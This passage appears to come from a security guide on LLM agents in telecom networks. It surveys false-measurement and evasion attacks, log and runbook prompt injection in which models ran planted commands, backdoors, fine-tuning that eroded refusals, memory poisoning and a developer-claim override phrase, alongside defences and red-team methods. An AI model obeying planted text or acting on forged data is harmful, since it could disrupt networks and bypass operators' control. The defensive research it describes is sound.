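The experiments on false measurements come from O-RAN, but the decision-making models they targeted were conventional machine-learning models. They used an LLM only as a detector.

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) examines false performance indicators, such as throughput and the share of radio capacity in use. An attacker could forge reports on the E2 interface or take over the base station units that send them. The paper rates the danger greatest for traffic steering, where false figures can trigger bad handovers, and for energy saving, where they can lead the controller to switch off cells that people are using. It bases these ratings on analysis and does not measure the damage.

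Their experiment tested detection on an emulated network of 50 devices and three base stations. Over three hours, they recorded six indicators for each device every second. For some devices, they substituted random false values generated from the device's own statistics multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5. A neural network that examines sequences of reports found between 62% and 99% of the false data, and did best with long sequences and large changes. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most xApps but not for those that must act within 10 milliseconds. The false values were random, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector could choose smaller changes, though these would have a weaker effect.

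In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) measured a more deliberate attack on an xApp that classified radio interference and an rApp that switched off spare cells to save power. The attacker did not know how either model worked but could read its inputs and outputs and alter the inputs.

The attack had three steps.

1. The attacker recorded inputs together with the target's answers and trained a copy on them. The best copy of the xApp's model agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.
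2. Using the copy, the attacker calculated one small pattern of changes that would cause errors on most inputs.
3. The attacker added this pattern to fresh data before the target read it.

Calculating the pattern in advance made the attack fast enough for an xApp that must act within a second. Tailoring a change to each input took 1.4 to 4 seconds with the larger copies. At the largest change tested, the prepared pattern cut the xApp's accuracy to about 37%. On the power-saving rApp, the best attack without inside knowledge forced the exact decision the attacker wanted in 69% of attempts and some wrong decision in 90%. In an emulated network, the researchers switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and throughput fell sharply as the remaining cells took on the displaced users.

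Two standard ways of hardening such models, including training on altered data, forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not stop the attack. The experiment did not test the altered figures on an LLM. An LLM that relies on a false load figure could make the same mistake, though changes calculated to mislead another neural network might not affect it in the same way. The more direct risk is that an xApp misled by altered data passes a wrong answer to an LLM, which treats it as a finding.

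Researchers have also considered using LLMs to detect manipulated data. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* tested Llama 3.1 8B as an xApp that reads connection messages from the shared data layer. The messages included 20 instances of an attack that reuses another subscriber's temporary identifier to disrupt service. The researchers altered five messages by replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. A conventional anomaly detector crashed at the first altered message. The LLM processed all 1,016 messages, averaging at most 0.07 seconds per message.

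The LLM could process the messages, but it detected attacks poorly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.087 to 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conventional detector had scored above 0.75 in most configurations before anyone altered the data. *From Description to Detection* (2025), a follow-up, warns that changed characters could get past an LLM too. At these scores, an operator should not rely on an LLM to guard the shared database.

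### Restricting writers and authenticating sources

The first defence is to restrict write access, because this keeps some false data from entering. Each measurement should have one authorised writer, usually the component that made it. An application that only needs to read load figures should not be able to change them, and should store its own results separately. O-RAN's requirements support this through access rules based on an application's role or attributes. Gajjar and colleagues point out that loosely set roles defeat these rules, since an application with unnecessary write access can alter data that other applications depend on.

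Restricting access doesn't protect against a component that is authorised to write data and later becomes malicious. Mayhoub and colleagues describe runtime attestation, which detects unauthorised changes to a running xApp or rApp by comparing it with a trusted reference. However, an app that was already malicious when the operator approved it would still match its reference. Access limits also don't keep out malicious text, such as hostile device names, that legitimate components log.

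The receiving software should authenticate the source of each item. Certificates on both ends of the E2 interface would stop an outsider from forging the reports that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe. However, this protects the data only in transit, and anyone with write access to a database can change it afterwards. A digital signature attached by the source and stored with the measurement would reveal such a change.

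The operator should also record each data item's provenance: where it came from, when, and which systems handled it. Software can then reject stale or replayed reports, and the agent's display can separate a counter that a router measured from a sentence that a customer typed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving each field's origin all the way to the analyst's screen and requiring the model to cite the fields that support any finding of "benign".

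Authentication proves who sent a value, but not that the value is true. A compromised base station can sign false load figures with its genuine key.

### Typed fields and sanitised text

A typed field accepts only one kind of value. For the 40 cells, the agent might receive a cell identifier from a fixed list, a load between 0 and 100, a time and an alarm code. Software outside the model rejects anything else, so an attacker can't put a sentence in any of these fields. The same check would have caught the altered messages in the shared database. Their names come from a known set, so ordinary code can reject a name containing a foreign letter without using an LLM to judge whether it looks suspicious. The software should record the rejection as a possible attack and carry on, because the attacker benefits if a detector crashes or silently skips the message.

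Typed fields let through any false value within the permitted range. They also discard information, and an unfamiliar fault may have no alarm code. An operator could ask a second model without tools to read a ticket and fill in the fields. The format of its answer would be harmless, but the content could still be wrong. In the fixed-output results in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, injected text still changed many of the choices.

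Some text will have to remain, and the operator can sanitise it by removing or replacing the parts that outsiders control. A keyword filter does this badly, because an attacker's text may read as a plausible diagnosis and contain no suspicious words. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which replaces fields based on who can fill them, regardless of what they contain.

Before the agent goes live, the defender attacks the system using a harmless marker instead of hostile text, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can fill any field where it appears. An LLM helps write patterns that recognise records containing these fields. During operation, AIOpsShield replaces the content of each field with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the record. The same content always receives the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused most of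 the errors. Engineers keep access to the original content.

When the researchers repeated their attacks against agents with AIOpsShield, none succeeded. To test whether removing text made the agent less useful, they ran one agent three times on each of 12 tasks involving ordinary faults. It completed 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the sample is also too small to rule out a modest loss.

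AIOpsShield depends on finding every field that an outsider can fill. A missed request type leaves a gap, as does a record too irregular for a pattern to match. The researchers repeated their original attacks but did not test the defence against an attacker looking for such gaps. They also state that it does not cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool.

A telecom operator's engineers would have to repeat the setup for each vendor's equipment and whenever a software upgrade changed the log format. They should do this on a test network, because a flood of malformed requests could disrupt live service. Tickets are harder to protect because in a complaint about dropped calls, the customer's words are the evidence. Pasquini and colleagues could remove outsiders' text because it contributed little to solving their test faults, but an operator may have to keep it, mark it as untrusted and limit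 what the agent can do after reading it. Prompt-level defences, which tell the model how to treat untrusted text, can reduce the remaining risk but cannot remove it.

### Versioning and signing runbooks

Besides tampering with a real runbook, an attacker can make a planted command look as if it came from one. In *LogJack*, the most effective planted commands looked like official repair steps and cited invented runbook or procedure numbers. GPT-4o resisted one obvious injection in all five trials but carried out a disguised one, which cited a made-up procedure, in all five. Another model, Devstral 2, justified its command by stating that "The resolution is documented in the logs". Shah planted these references in logs, not in a runbook store, so the results only suggest how much damage a poisoned store could do.

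Operators can handle runbooks much as they handle software releases. Each runbook has an owner, a version number and an expiry date, by which the owner must review it again. Someone other than the author reviews every change, and the reviewer's system then signs the approved version. Before retrieval software passes a runbook to the agent, it checks the signature, confirms that no one has withdrawn that version and records which version it used.

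The agent should fetch procedures only from this store. If a log entry cites a runbook number, ordinary code can look it up and should warn the security team if the number is unknown or the steps differ from the signed version. Summaries the agent writes after an incident should stay in a separate, unsigned collection until a person has reviewed them, so that the agent cannot later retrieve a customer's words as an approved procedure.

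Signing doesn't protect against a mistake the reviewer missed, or a harmful change by an insider who can both edit and approve. It also doesn't ensure that the agent applies a good procedure to the right case. Some of Shah's harmless control logs described incidents that engineers had already resolved and the steps they took. Across all the harmless logs, Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Records of past repairs should therefore show a clear status and date, and the agent should not treat them as current instructions.

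### Comparing independent measurements

The remaining defence is to compare different measurements of the same traffic. A false number should disagree with the others, even if it comes from an authorised, authenticated source in the correct format. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a cloud provider's wide-area network, where a central controller chooses routes. The paper found that incorrect inputs to the controller had caused more than a third of the network's major outages over five years.

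In one outage, faulty software gave the controller a map that lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller calculated routes that were good for that map but congested the real network. Its simple checks had confirmed only that the map wasn't empty and that every region had some capacity.

CrossCheck relies on the fact that traffic leaving one end of a link should arrive at the other. If one router's counter is faulty, its readings differ from those of its neighbours. If the controller's estimate of total demand is wrong, it doesn't match the counters all along the affected paths. CrossCheck can therefore distinguish a broken counter from a false input. It runs separately from the control software, so a bug in one is less likely to affect the other.

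CrossCheck ran alongside a production network for four weeks without intervening. It detected the one known incident of incorrect input and raised no false alarms during normal operation. In simulation, it detected every error of 5% or more in the demand estimate and raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of the router signals were missing or corrupted.

CrossCheck is designed to detect bugs, whose errors are not coordinated, but an attacker who controls several routers could make their counters agree with each other. The method also compares traffic measurements with each other, while a telecom operator often has to compare traffic with radio load, which is only loosely related to it.

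### A cell that reports 95% load

Suppose one of the 40 cells is the only cell at a small site, so all the traffic on the site's transport link belongs to it. The cell reports that 95% of its radio capacity is in use. Past records show that it carries about 600 megabits per second when full under typical signal conditions, so the router at the far end of the link should measure about 570. It measures 180, which fits a load of 30%.

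One intruder is unlikely to control both the router and the base station, because they belong to different domains, have different administrators and report through different systems. The operator allows a difference of 20 percentage points because the conversion from traffic to load is rough. The gap here is 65 points, so software marks the load as disputed and passes both figures to the agent. The policy gate refuses any handover change that relies on the disputed value.

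The 95% figure may still be true. Phones with a weak signal or interference need more radio capacity to carry the same data, so a cell can be full while it carries little traffic. Signal-quality reports could show whether this is happening, but they reach the operator through the same base station and may be false too. The core network offers a more independent check. If it shows no more active sessions than on a quiet evening, and neighbouring cells report no unusual interference, an engineer has good reason to inspect the base station.

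A falsely low load figure is easier to expose than a falsely high one. If the cell reported 10% load while the router counted 570 megabits per second, there would be hardly any innocent explanation, because radio capacity limits how much traffic a cell can carry. For energy saving, the falsely low figure is the one that matters, because it could lead software to switch off a busy cell.

Which defence works depends on how the 95% arose.

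| What happened | Restricted write access | Authenticated source | Comparison with transport traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An xApp overwrote the stored figure | Prevents it if the xApp can only read | Detects it if a signature stays with the figure | Detects the gap |
| An outsider forged a report on the E2 interface | No effect | Rejects the report | Detects the gap if the report gets through |
| An intruder took over the base station | No effect | Accepts the false figure as genuine | Detects the gap |
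| Many phones have a weak signal | Accepts the true figure | Accepts the true figure | Raises a false alarm |
| An attacker's phones fill the cell with real traffic | No effect | Accepts the true figure | Finds no gap, because the router counts that traffic too |

Typed fields and sanitisation do not help in any of these cases, because 95 is a valid load and contains no text. Signing the runbook protects only the procedure that the agent applies afterwards.

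A patient attacker could also stay within the tolerance, for example by raising the reported load from 30% to 45%, a gap of 15 points. Tightening the tolerance would catch this but cause more false alarms whenever signal conditions change. The operator can instead track the average gap over days, because errors from weak signals and rounding vary while a deliberate bias tends to persist. This may eventually expose the manipulation, but by then the agent could have made many decisions based on the false figures.

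## Choosing, hardening and testing the model

Some false figures and planted text will get past the data checks. The damage they do depends partly on what the operator lets the model decide, so the operator should settle that before comparing models.

### Interpreting a request and choosing an action

An operator can limit an LLM to interpreting requests and let a separate numerical component choose the action from a catalogue that engineers have validated. Alternatively, the LLM can write the configuration itself.

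Suppose an engineer asks the system to keep video calls usable until ten o'clock in the district served by the 40 cells. In the catalogue design, the LLM turns this into a structured objective that lists the cells, the goal of reducing congestion and an end time of 22:00. An optimiser then reads the load figures and selects one of four handover profiles that engineers have tested, so the LLM never writes a threshold. In the direct design, the LLM itself reads the load figures and writes 40 new thresholds.

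Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning*, argue for the catalogue design because an unconstrained LLM may generate unsafe or infeasible settings. They tested selectors that received objectives in structured form and, for each period, chose one of four methods for placing and routing services: shortest path, lowest latency, lowest energy, or a method trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions earn a high score). The best selector, built from decision trees, scored 0.751 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.720 for the best single method and 0.705 for a set of hand-written rules. A simpler learned selector scored only 0.685, so an operator should compare any learned selector with plain rules before adopting it. Racedo and colleagues plan to have an LLM produce the structured objectives but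 have not tested this.

Their figures also show how much harm a valid choice can do. The lowest-energy method failed to serve about 281 requests per period, compared with 90 for the best selector. An attacker who got the LLM to record "save energy" instead of "reduce congestion" could therefore roughly triple the failures, even if the selector chose only methods in the catalogue. The engineer should see and confirm the structured objective before the selector uses it.

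Engineers have to revalidate the catalogue after upgrades, and a person must take over if an unfamiliar fault has no suitable entry. The selector also depends on measurements, so small, calculated changes to them might mislead it, as happened with an xApp in earlier experiments.

An LLM that writes configuration can respond to faults nobody anticipated, but it makes more mistakes. In 2025 results from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, even the top models scored under 30 on a test of turning requests into valid configuration (Powell, *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*). GSMA's benchmark community concluded that operators should combine general models with specialised components.

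*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared direct control by an LLM with a design that adds checks, using 500 requests to adjust network slices (shares of a network set aside for particular services). When the LLM sent its policies straight to the network, it was correct 96.8% of the time. Some of its 16 errors had a valid format but the wrong meaning, so a format check would have missed them.

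In the checked design, an LLM filled in a "contract" that named the cell and slice, the target and an existing control method. A second LLM compared the contract with the conversation and sent back errors for correction. Ordinary software then calculated the throughput target and used past performance to check whether it was achievable. This design got 499 of the 500 requests right. It took 11.8 seconds instead of 8.5 on the simplest requests, but was faster on those that needed three or more rounds.

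The two designs used different models, so the contract may not account for the whole improvement. An LLM checked the meaning, so only part of the protection was deterministic. The test also did not include an attacker.

Other research designs fall between these two. In *EvoRIC* (2026), an LLM on the near-real-time controller writes radio settings such as power levels. Software checks them against physical limits and falls back on a conservative configuration if they fail. That check would stop an impossible power level but might miss a permitted one applied to the wrong cell. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), an LLM adjusts slice budgets every few minutes and leaves faster decisions to reinforcement learning, a division that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) also describes. When the researchers removed the checks on budget and risk, large actions caused side effects that set off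 further corrective actions.

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* recommends treating an LLM's output as a proposal to verify, but it would also let a small language model rewrite the goals and operating bounds of the fast controllers. A manipulated model could then loosen the limits meant to contain it, so no model should be able to change the outermost bounds.

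For live changes, the catalogue is the safer default. Direct writing suits drafts that an engineer will review, especially for faults outside the catalogue.

### The model's supply chain

The operator has to know which model is running and what went into it. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (Bose and Adyapak, 2026) reports that many telecom companies use third-party models through a provider's interface, and that smaller operators often have limited governance over them. The table lists a check for each main risk and what the check can miss.

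| Risk | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced or altered the weights | Verify the publisher's signature and the file's hash (a fingerprint calculated from its contents) each time the model loads | A harmful change made before the publisher signed the file |
| Fine-tuning weakened the model or taught it something false | Record the source of all training data; run the same safety and injection tests before and after | Weaknesses outside the tests |
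| The model contains a backdoor | Search training data for odd phrases paired with unusual actions; compare its answers with those of an unrelated model | A trigger that nobody tries |
| The provider changes the model without notice | Fix a dated version where possible; replay reference cases every day | Changes that do not affect those cases |
| Network data leaks to the provider | Capture outgoing requests from a test system that contains invented subscribers; check the contract on storage and training | Misuse or a breach at the provider |

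Ericsson relays OWASP's advice to keep an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, data sets and software in an AI system. If a model or library turns out to be compromised, the operator can use the inventory to find every affected agent.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on specialised material, can make it less safe even when the telecom data used is harmless. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on telecom questions and answers, then tested them with TeleHarm, a set of 125 harmful requests on subjects from radio jamming to subscriber privacy. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The share of unsafe answers from Llama 2 rose from 2.3% to 28%, and the other two models reached 22% and 26%. Two published telecom models, trained for longer on standards and papers, gave unsafe answers to 44% and 50% of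 the requests.

None of this required poisoned data. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that tables, lists and formulas, which are common in telecom documents, can push a model's weights in the same direction as harmful examples. Three repairs largely restored the refusals. One mixed 2,500 examples of safe refusals into the largest data set, which cut Llama 2's unsafe answers to 5.5% without reducing its accuracy on telecom questions. Another blended the layers that had drifted furthest with those of a safer model, which cut unsafe answers to 3.5%.

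The models were small and are now old. A model that refuses to explain how to jam a base station may still follow an instruction hidden in a log, so an operator should test both behaviours after fine-tuning.

Backdoors are harder to test for. Two models of unrelated origin are unlikely to share a trigger, so an unexplained difference between their answers to the same case deserves investigation. Agreement is only weak evidence that neither model has a backdoor, because the case may not have contained the trigger. The catalogue design limits what a backdoor can do, since even a triggered model can select only an action that engineers have validated.

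The operator cannot use hashes to check a model on a provider's servers, because it never holds the file. The provider may also change the filters or settings around the model without changing the model's name. Reference cases for the 40 cells might include a real crowd, a failed site, an outdated runbook and several planted instructions. An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the operator should repeat each case and track the share of correct results. If that share drops suddenly, the agent should lose its permission to propose live changes until engineers have retested it.

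Prompts sent to a provider can reveal network layouts and faults as well as customer data. Bose and Adyapak consider telecom records unusually sensitive because the records combine people's movements with their communications over long periods. The 40-cell decision requires load figures but not subscribers' identities, so software should remove identities before building the prompt.

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI* argues that the risk of leakage effectively rules out commercial model interfaces for controlling the RAN, and recommends running open-weight models on the operator's premises. Ericsson, which sells a cloud-hosted alternative, says that prompts and answers stay in a controlled environment, isolated from model providers, and that nobody uses them to improve the underlying models. An operator should ask for evidence of that isolation as well as a contractual promise.

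Local hosting removes the outside provider, but data can still leak in other ways. Bose and Adyapak note that anyone who can read the agent's logs or its document store may find the same data there. A model fine-tuned on call records may also memorise and repeat them. Differential privacy, which adds calculated noise during training, reduces this risk but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Leaving subscriber records out of the training data avoids the risk.

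### How prompt-level defences work

Prompt-level defences change the text a model receives, train it to treat some text as more important, or use a second model to check the result. Operators can combine four of them.

- *Instruction hierarchy.* The developer trains the model to put the operator's standing instructions above a user's message, and the user's message above text from tools and documents.
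- *Marking untrusted text.* Software places a ticket or log between labels, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat everything between them as data.
- *Reminders.* Software repeats the task and its limits after the untrusted text, because a long log can separate the original instructions from the point where the model starts its answer.
- *A second model as judge.* Another LLM compares the proposed action with the task and flags a mismatch.

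For the 40 cells, a judge could assess whether the evidence supports the diagnosis of a crowd. Ordinary code can check whether the proposal lists only permitted cells more reliably than the judge can.

These defences make a successful attack less likely, but the model can still follow the attacker's text. Labels and reminders are part of the same input as the planted sentence, and the model has only a learned tendency to give them more weight. A database, by contrast, refuses a write from an account without permission, however persuasive the request. In Pandey and Bhujang's log experiments, marking fields weakened some attacks, but one still succeeded in most summaries.

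A judge has a similar weakness. If it reads the attacker's text, it may accept the same false diagnosis, particularly if it shares training data with the first model. Showing it only the proposal and trusted facts keeps the text from reaching it directly, but may leave it without enough evidence to detect a wrong diagnosis.

A small failure rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a defence stops 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a public web service may accept that many requests within minutes. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker can learn from failures and improve the text.

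### How a bad instruction lasts and spreads

Memory can make one successful injection affect many later decisions. Suppose the agent lowers the handover threshold to relieve congestion at a crowded event, and the load then falls because the event ends. The agent may save a note that the lower threshold fixed the congestion, treat that note as evidence next time, and write another note that supports the first. OWASP, as cited by Ericsson, calls this "bootstrap poisoning" and advises against automatically feeding an agent's output into trusted memory. The agent can start this cycle by itself, but an attacker could also start it by planting a sentence.

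An agent's memory is safer if it stores checked results instead of the agent's own account of them. In *ORION* (2026), a research system, an LLM advises a reinforcement-learning controller. The system records a plan's structure, the network conditions at the time and whether a verifier found the plan feasible. This record is only as reliable as the verifier's data. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date and name its source, so that engineers can delete everything derived from a source that turns out to be false. Bose and Adyapak equate access to an agent's memory with access to the network, and call for encryption and strict access controls.

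An altered tool description can spread a bad instruction to every task that uses the tool. If someone adds an instruction to the description to include all neighbouring cells in every proposal, the agent's requests may change even though the tool's code has not. Engineers should review and sign the description together with the code. The software that loads tools can then reject any description whose hash differs from the approved one and show an engineer the changed words.

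An agent in a chain may treat the previous agent's output as more trustworthy than the ticket it was based on. Bose and Adyapak warn that a compromised agent could direct others to collect sensitive logs or modify workflows. They recommend tracking which agent's output led to which later action. If a ticket's untrusted label stays attached to one agent's summary of it, the next agent's tools can apply stricter limits.

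A shared protocol might let an injection spread further. Model Context Protocol is a general standard for connecting models to tools and data, and TeleMCP adapts the idea to telecom by giving agents in the RAN, transport network and core a common format for exchanging context. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI* argues that text planted at the radio edge could spread through this format across the whole network, but does not test this. Gajjar and Shah, who wrote the paper, also helped develop TeleMCP.

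For this attack route to work, hostile text in a phone's crash report would have to survive in a log, and the RAN agent would have to copy it into a message. An agent in the core would then have to act on the text and have a tool that could cause harm. A shared protocol makes the middle of this route easier, because the text does not have to pass through a different translation at each boundary.

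The same protocol could also block the planted text. TeleMCP filters and structures telemetry before a model reads it, which in one test used about 81% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than a general-purpose version of the protocol. If messages between domains contained only typed fields, they could not carry a planted sentence. The main check is therefore whether messages between agents have free-text fields, and which agents can act on their contents.

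### Separating ordinary error from induced error

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its results need to be compared with normal operation, because an LLM also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Bimo and colleagues counted 16 failures in direct control, and Powell reported low configuration scores, both without an attack. The comparison helps separate these ordinary errors from induced errors, which the attacker's input causes.

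Suppose an agent gets 8 of 200 congestion cases wrong, and 38 of the same 200 wrong after testers add hostile text. Its ordinary error rate is 4%, and the attack adds 15 percentage points. The operator needs both figures because the remedies differ. Better documents or a more capable model may reduce ordinary errors, but for errors caused by the attack, the operator needs to block the route the hostile text took or limit the agent's authority.

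### GSMA's red-team exercise

The best-known public exercise on a telecom model was the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* at the MWC Barcelona trade show in 2025. GSMA, Khalifa University and the testing company Datumo invited people to attack TelecomGPT, the university's telecom model, and other LLMs that they did not name. The organizers planned for 80 to 100 participants in three 25-minute rounds. About 40 took part, including developers, regulators and telecom executives.

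GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* (2025) describes a test in which every participant attacked every model without knowing which one it was. An attack succeeded if at least two of three judges approved it.

The exercise used 25 misinformation prompts, designed to make a model agree with a false statement. In *Building Trust in Telecom AI*, Bariah divides the successful attacks as follows.

| Category | Example | Share of successful attacks |
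|---|---|---|
| Other misinformation | 5G removes the need for fibre networks | 43.5% |
| Historical information | A wrong date for the first GSM call | 20.5% |
| Frequencies | Wi-Fi 6 operates at 3.5 GHz | 19.4% |
| Performance claims | 5G provides infinite bandwidth | 13.3% |
| Authority override | "I'm your developer", with an order to ignore the rules | 2.5% |

These percentages are not success rates, which would require the number of attempts in each category. Bariah does not give those numbers, an overall success rate, or a breakdown by model. Frequency claims may have produced more successes than performance claims only because participants tried them more often.

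Plausible technical falsehoods misled the models when they linked real telecom terms incorrectly. Absolute statements, such as "5G signals cannot pass through glass", also seemed to make the models agree confidently. But the exercise did not compare these prompts with neutral questions on the same facts. A model that agreed with a wrong date might have given that date anyway, so the results do not show which errors the prompts caused.

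Unverified claims to be a developer or administrator also succeeded. Bariah calls them powerful, although they account for only 2.5% of the successes. That share may be low because participants rarely tried such claims or because the claims often failed. Either way, a user's role should come from the login system, not from what the user says in the conversation.

The participants attacked chat models, not agents with network tools. A false answer could still reach the network through an engineer. Bariah's example is someone who misconfigures live equipment after a model repeats false spectrum information. In *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, a shorter version of the findings, Bariah recommends checking technical claims against verified databases. For the 40 cells, software should look up the permitted handover range and ignore a ticket's claim that a new release has widened it.

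### Red-teaming a network agent

An operator can adapt the exercise to its own agent by adding tools, matched cases and the entry points from its threat model.

1. Write down the outcomes that count as failure, such as proposing a change outside the 40 cells or withholding a necessary one.
2. Collect cases with known correct answers, and run them without an attack to measure ordinary error.
3. Add one attack at a time to the same cases. Use log text, tickets, runbooks, memory, tool descriptions and messages from other agents, and include false technical claims, false roles and false measurements.
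4. Run each version several times on a copy of the system that intercepts every tool call.
5. Let the testers see the results and revise their attacks, as a real attacker would.
6. Score the proposed action separately from the explanation, because an agent may describe an attack correctly and still make the harmful request.

The more authority an agent has, the more test runs the operator needs. Bariah recommends red-teaming every quarter, but a provider may replace a model between rounds, so engineers should also repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory.

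Published results for newer models can help narrow the choice, but few come from tests on network operations. Shah's tests, for example, used cloud logs. A news summary, *TELUS Digital Benchmark Finds AI Model Vulnerabilities Ranging From 1.3% to 93%*, describes a supplier's general test of 34 models with more than 620,000 attacks. It reports that smaller models were most at risk and reasoning models least. The summary gives too little detail to choose between particular models.

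In ETSI's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability*, AT&T says that its fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 at finding the causes of network faults. A small model like this is cheaper to run on the operator's premises and may diagnose faults better, but it could be easier to manipulate. The operator should therefore run both the clean cases and the attacks on every candidate, using the exact version it intends to deploy.

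## Enforcing policy outside the model

Even the best candidate in those tests will sometimes propose what an attacker wants. An operator can limit the harm by having separate software decide whether to run each tool call the model proposes, based on facts that neither the model nor the attacker can change.

Many agents lack such a check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three restricted which tools an agent could use, but none, by default, checked whether the values in each call were authorised. Such a toolkit can confirm that a payment request contains an account number in the right format without checking whose account it is. Developers can add this check, so an assessor should ask to see it.

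An external check works against both planted text and hidden backdoors, because either one must trigger a tool call to change the network directly. The check does not stop an engineer from acting on a false explanation from the model.

Bilal and colleagues define each level of agent authority by the tools the agent can read with, the tools it can write with, and the gates it cannot bypass. They treat drafting a change as a separate permission from applying it. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems. Most experiments on policy gates use simulated tools.

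### Building a policy gate

The first step is to sort tools by the harm they could do. *NetInjectBench* uses four classes, shown here with telecom examples and a reasonable default for each.

| Class | Telecom example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk read | Cell load, logs, runbooks | Allow within the agent's area |
| Sensitive read | Network topology, subscriber locations | Allow only when the task requires it |
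| Low-risk write | Open a ticket, draft a change | Allow up to a fixed number per hour |
| High-impact write | Change a handover threshold, isolate a device | Require a matching approval |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, adds a class for destructive actions such as deletion, which the gate always refuses on live systems. On test systems, agents can make most changes without approval. An action's class should depend on its arguments as well as the tool, because the same tool might change one cell or 4,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests rating each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it.

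Each agent also needs its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes workload identity, which lets a program prove what it is without a stored password or key that someone could copy. The SPIFFE standard issues these identities as certificates or signed tokens. *AI Identity* (2026) relays advice to register a responsible owner for every identity. It also warns that authenticating both ends of a connection is not enough for agents. A certificate can show which agent is calling, but not whether its current task justifies the call.

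*Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) proposes an authorisation system for agents that manage a telecom network. Separate agents collect data, propose actions, predict their effects, evaluate the options and carry out the chosen one. Each agent's certificate states its role, and the system checks every query against that role and the agent's current task. It denies access by default, does not let one agent inherit another's permissions, and ends the session after an unauthorised query.

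For the 40 cells, the agent that diagnoses congestion would have no credential for writing settings. The agent that applies the change would receive a credential that covers only those cells and expires within minutes. The operator's software, rather than the agent, should attach the agent's identity to each call. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the identity arrives separately from the arguments the agent controls, so a manipulated agent cannot claim a more powerful role.

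The gate then checks that the cells, threshold and duration in the call are within the agent's limits. A small programming error can defeat a check like this. An early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate for payments, accepted the special value NaN ("not a number"). A check that rejects only amounts above a limit lets NaN through, because any such comparison with NaN is false. The corrected code requires a finite number between zero and the limit.

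After that repair, none of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded, and neither did any of 29 unauthorised calls from an LLM attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals and adapt. In a separate test, the gate allowed all ten harmless calls. All of these samples are small.

For a high-impact write, the gate next retrieves trusted metadata from the change request in the operator's change-management system. It compares the approved tool, equipment, setting and time window with the proposed call, without using the ticket that the agent read.

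Finally, the gate allows the call, refuses it, or replaces it with a safe action such as fetching logs or opening a ticket. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* recommends applying the rules that forbid actions first, then those that permit them, and sending any remaining calls to a person. The gate needs a rule for its own failures. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) allows a call if the gate's code crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate work, while ScopeGate refuses the call on any error. Refusal is safer for network changes, since otherwise an attacker could get a call approved by finding an input that crashes the gate. Engineers then need a way to make urgent repairs under their own credentials when the gate is down.

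Policy checks written in ordinary code take little compute. In *NOMOS* (2026), such a check took about 3 microseconds per decision, while an alternative that used an LLM to verify actions made 347 model calls across 250 simulated tasks. The two did not differ significantly in task success.

### What NetInjectBench measured

*NetInjectBench* compares a gate with other defences on network-operations tasks. In each of its 130 scenarios, an agent receives a task and a piece of operational text, such as a ticket, a log excerpt or a chat message. The text is harmless in 40 scenarios, contains a crude attack in 40, such as an order to ignore policy, and contains a plausible attack in another 40, such as a false approval or runbook update. The last 10 involve a legitimate, approved configuration change. The agent chooses one of six simulated tools, which read telemetry, logs, runbooks or topology,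 open a ticket, or change a configuration.

The experiments used three locally run models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Testing each model on 80 attack scenarios produced 240 cases for each of seven settings, except the setting that used only safety instructions, which had 238 because two outputs were unusable.

| Setting | Unsafe actions, crude attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Useful actions |
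|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% | 16.67% |
| Safety instructions | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% | 72.69% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% | 75.00% |
| Untrusted text marked | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% | 77.50% |
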